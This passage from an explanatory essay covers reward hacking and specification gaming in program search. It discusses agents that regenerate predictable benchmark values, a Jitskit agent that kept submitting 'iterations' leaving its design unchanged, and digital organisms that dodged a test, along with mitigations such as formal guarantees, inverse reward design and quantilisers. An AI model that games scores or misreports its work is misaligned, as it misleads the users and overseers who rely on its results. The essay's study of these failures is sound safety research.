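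The argument applies only when the search can find substitutes for a blocked result, the options are too varied for anyone to list, and nobody has stated exactly what is valuable. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because anyone can check all nine squares. If playing in the centre is banned, no remaining square is almost the centre. Charles Ofria's digital organisms met all three conditions. When he corrected the inputs in his test environment, organisms evolved that performed the forbidden tasks only some of the time.

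Arbital recommends listing the permitted strategies instead of the forbidden ones. A positive requirement can have much the same effect. For example, the revised cache evaluator required exactly as many tokens as the budget allowed, so the optimiser could not exploit a nearby number. By contrast, Jitskit's rule against hashing the key during a read forbids one method of regenerating values, and there may be others.

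In a comment below the article, a reader addressed as Paul replies that "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looks so hopeless that sensible people will not build powerful systems that way. Paul may be right about future systems, but many current searches over programs combine a score with a growing list of checks.

The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests learning a more general patch from several specific ones. This should work best when the exploits share an identifiable fault. The key-value store that kept only prefixes and the one that kept only a bitmap used different tricks, but neither kept its clients' data, and a test with unpredictable values would catch both. Arbital's article argues that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover human values in general, because they have so many aspects.

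Patches can also be too broad, as the scrambled-key test would have been for a user whose keys really were dense. Repeated rejection can also narrow the search. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Jitskit, describes a 50-round run in which the agent stopped making real changes at round 22. According to the agent's log, every substantial departure had slowed the store, failed a correctness test or timed out, so it kept submitting "iterations" that left the best design unchanged. A later run with a more encouraging prompt found a faster design. Correctness tests caused only some of those failures, but each extra test gives an agent another reason to stay close to what already passes.

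### Failures too rare to notice

A person cannot patch a fault that has never shown itself. If each read fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* reads is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately 1 − e^(−*np*).

This reaches 95% when *np* is about 3. The torn read in Jitskit's store occurred about once per 225 million reads, so a test needs about 675 million reads to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The table compares that fault with one ten times rarer. The first row is for a 30-second test at two million reads a second, and the last is for the largest number of checked reads that Liu and colleagues report for a single run.

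| Reads checked | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 225 million | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 2.25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 23% | 3% |
| 675 million | 95% | 26% |
| 1.07 billion | 99% | 38% |

"Rare" is relative to the test. A live service handling two million reads a second would return a torn value about every two minutes.

The rate is uncertain because it comes from only three failures. A standard 95% interval runs from one failure per 77 million reads to one per 1.1 billion. At the lower rate, 675 million reads would have had only a 46% chance of revealing the fault.

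The formula also holds only if the test can trigger the failure. A 30-second run will not expose a log that fills up after an hour, however many reads it makes. Longer and more varied tests help, but each covers only the conditions that somebody thought to create. This limit is the strongest reason to consider approaches that do not wait for a failure.

### Guarantees written in advance

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Engineers do not certify a nuclear plant by running it and fixing whatever goes wrong. The position paper describes a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes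 that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why tests cannot provide this. Skilled testers may miss a serious failure, and somebody could have planted one that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, they say, one could conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. By the arithmetic for torn reads, however, a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million without failing, and 95% confidence would require about three million. Even then, the result would hold only while conditions stayed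 the same, and other drivers could become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

Theory has made other kinds of engineering much safer. By some estimates, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a later failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

For a key-value store, the specification could require that every read return the last value written under its key, for all possible values and all orders of events. Proving that a program meets this requirement would have ruled out the torn read, however rare, and the programs that regenerated predictable values. The specification doesn't have to describe everything the user wants. A safety specification covers unacceptable effects and can leave speed to an ordinary score.

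The best objection is that any mistake in the specification or world model is also a mistake in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the reasons AI safety is hard. Concepts such as harm and causation have formal definitions, but none is easy to apply in general. The world model may be just as hard to get right. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that a world model can predict accurately and still be unsafe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

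Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a system can be checked against several specifications, or a learned distribution over them, and that the world model should err on the side of caution. Several specifications protect against an omission only if at least one of them contains the missing requirement. A cautious model protects against errors it can bound, but it also forbids some safe actions.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes another alternative, in which agents keep correcting a predictive model as they act while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites work on parts of this scheme but presents the whole as a research vision. The system would need a new proof whenever a change to the model affected an existing one.

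The main drawback is that somebody has to formalise the requirements and the environment before the first run, which is practical for a storage engine but far harder for medical advice. Even then, they may overlook a requirement.

### The written reward as evidence

People overlook things mainly because they write with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. The robot should interpret that evidence by considering how well the reward would have worked in the situations the designer had in mind.

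In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on a map of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not cover. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive through the lava.

Let *v* be the weights Alice writes down, *w* the weights she truly cares about, and *M* the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she chooses *v* with probability

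*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β E[*w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is a route, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as steps, grass cells and lava cells. E averages over the routes a robot would take on the training map if it optimised *v*. The constant β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Under the formula, she is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by her true standards, on the map she had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible *w*.

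Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1 and Alice can write only two rewards. One leads to a route of six steps with no grass, the other to a route of four steps with three cells of grass. Each step lowers a route's value to her by 1. If each grass cell lowers it by a further 2, the routes are worth −6 and −10 to her, and she writes the grass-avoiding reward with probability 98%. If she doesn't care about grass, they are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 12%. She is therefore about 8 times as likely to write the grass-avoiding reward if she minds grass as if she doesn't, so seeing her write it is evidence that she does.

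Neither route contains lava, so a penalty for lava changes none of these figures. Her choice provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before.

The robot must then act sensibly on its uncertainty about the reward. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a lava penalty of 20, and each step scores −1. A four-step route across one lava cell scores −4 without the penalty and −24 with it, or −6 on average. An eight-step detour scores −8. A robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the plan with the best worst case across the plausible rewards, which here is the detour.

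"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots in a simulated grid world. The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Robots that inferred the true reward from the written one entered the lava less often than robots that took the written one literally. The inference also helped against a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed about the target during training but disagreed about lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that inferred the reward had to reason from the labels instead of the raw observations, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be about the reward.

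A coding agent could reason in the same way. If a benchmark's values are predictable, the agent cannot tell from the benchmark whether the user needs them stored or would accept regenerated ones, so a cautious agent would store them.

The paper acknowledges that this caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also works poorly if the robot's list of possible rewards does not include the true reward or something close to it. For example, if the robot describes the ground only by colour, there may be no reward in its list that penalises lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise requires a prior over true rewards that the system can update. The original method also treats Alice's errors as simple noise, although people have systematic blind spots.

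Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address the first difficulty by proposing that the robot use its uncertainty to ask Alice questions. It needs only one answer to learn whether she wants the gold. The second difficulty remains, because a robot cannot ask about a distinction it cannot represent. The method also requires a lot of computation, since it has to work out how robots would behave under many possible rewards.

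### Weaker optimisation

Another way to handle an imperfect score is to optimise it less strongly. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* ranks some ordinary range of actions, such as those people usually take, by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where she worked, gives the main guarantee. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times that of acting at random from the ordinary range, and with *q* = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

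A quantiliser chooses only from a fraction *q* of the range, so it picks any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as usual. If harm is never negative, its average can rise by no more than the same factor, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The toy model of selection, in which one candidate in a thousand contains an exploit, shows the effect. The figures assume a large pool of candidates.

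| *q* | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

Taking the single best of 10,000 candidates gave an expected value of −5.0. Picking at random from the top tenth of the same candidates (*q* = 0.1) gave 1.2, and a longer search does not lower that value. But a *q* of 0.001 is disastrous, and someone who did not know how common exploits were could not tell that it was too small.

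Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the conditions for the guarantee, taking the ordinary range from human demonstrations. Suppose that unwritten requirements lower the demonstrators' performance below their score by at most *k* on average, and that these requirements never make a result better than its score. Then the quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. The idea behind the limit *k*, as the post *When to use quantilization* explains, is that teachers may forget to write down a failure but should not frequently commit it themselves. Carey proves that if the score can also underestimate performance without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

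Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, one of which rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilisers beat a full optimiser on all three. They clearly beat simple imitation only on the hopping task, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task the theory covers. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines, which overstates the results.

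Long tasks pose a deeper problem, because a quantiliser that makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as usual. MIRI notes this weakness in repeated settings. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses it by extending the method to tasks with many steps, and gives an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the task grows.

Developers of language models more often use a penalty, maximising the score minus β times the KL divergence from a *reference policy*, usually the model before this stage of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If an exploit makes up one in a thousand of the reference model's responses, a model that always uses it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Switching entirely to an equally rare but excellent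 response would produce the same divergence, and so the same penalty.

The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a strong penalty keeps performance close to that of a mediocre reference policy, while a weak one lets the exploits return. *MONA* (2025) adds that nobody can judge the right strength if the overseer does not notice the exploits.

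Newer methods partly address this problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives the penalty strength from the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward. The penalty is proportional to √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, which is about 0.5 when *r* is 0.9 and 1.7 when *r* is 0.5. Training then raises a cautious lower estimate of the true improvement over the reference policy. Someone still has to supply a reasonable value of *r*. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a regularised rule for searches that keep the best of *N* responses, and the rule's performance does not deteriorate as *N* grows.

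The score cannot show when true quality has peaked, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that a sound rule for stopping early needs separate, protected evidence of quality. It also cautions against copying limits from one kind of search to another. A cap on the number of edits to a prompt does not work like a KL penalty, because one small edit can change a model's behaviour completely. The paper notes that a hard constraint, such as a filter on permitted changes, sometimes removes an exploit more directly than any of these limits.

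All these methods lose unusual successes along with unusual failures. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres is nothing like an ordinary guess, so a quantiliser would need a *q* so small that its guarantee would be worthless. A strong search is the better choice when a valid proof can confirm the result, as one did for this arrangement.

### Combining these methods with revision

Revision works only when a person can recognise the fault and the first failure does little harm, so it suits an experimental storage engine but not a reactor. A written guarantee requires a person to decide more in advance. The two approaches work well in sequence. Jitskit's developers learned from the torn read that every overwrite must change the version number. Once someone has stated that rule, a proof can cover every possible order of events and replace hundreds of millions of test reads. A person would still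 have to choose the rule, because no algorithm can always find a suitable refinement.

Inverse reward design needs the designer to record the conditions behind each reward and answer questions, and it can then treat a revision as further evidence about the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one estimate of the true reward. If two maps each gave 8 to 1 evidence that Alice minds grass, together they would give 64 to 1.

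The calculation assumes that Alice's rewards are independent of one another, given what she truly wants. Successive versions of one specification violate this assumption, because each is an edited copy of the last and may repeat its mistakes. But if Alice adds a map with lava, her new reward provides evidence about lava, so the robot no longer has to guess.

To limit optimisation, developers need examples of acceptable behaviour or a measure of quality that the search cannot influence. The limits do not identify the requirement missing from the specification. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers need to work on both the reward and the strength of optimisation, because weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward and a better-shaped reward cannot withstand unlimited optimisation.

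One way to do this is to search in short stages. In the toy model, a run of 100 candidates has a 9.5% chance of producing an exploit. If an exploit appears, it wins the run, so a person reviewing the winner may notice it and correct the evaluator before a longer search builds on it. The reviewer's judgement must not come from the system under review, or co-adaptation could leave both with the same mistake. Reviewing 100 such winners also takes far less reading than inspecting all 10,000 candidates.
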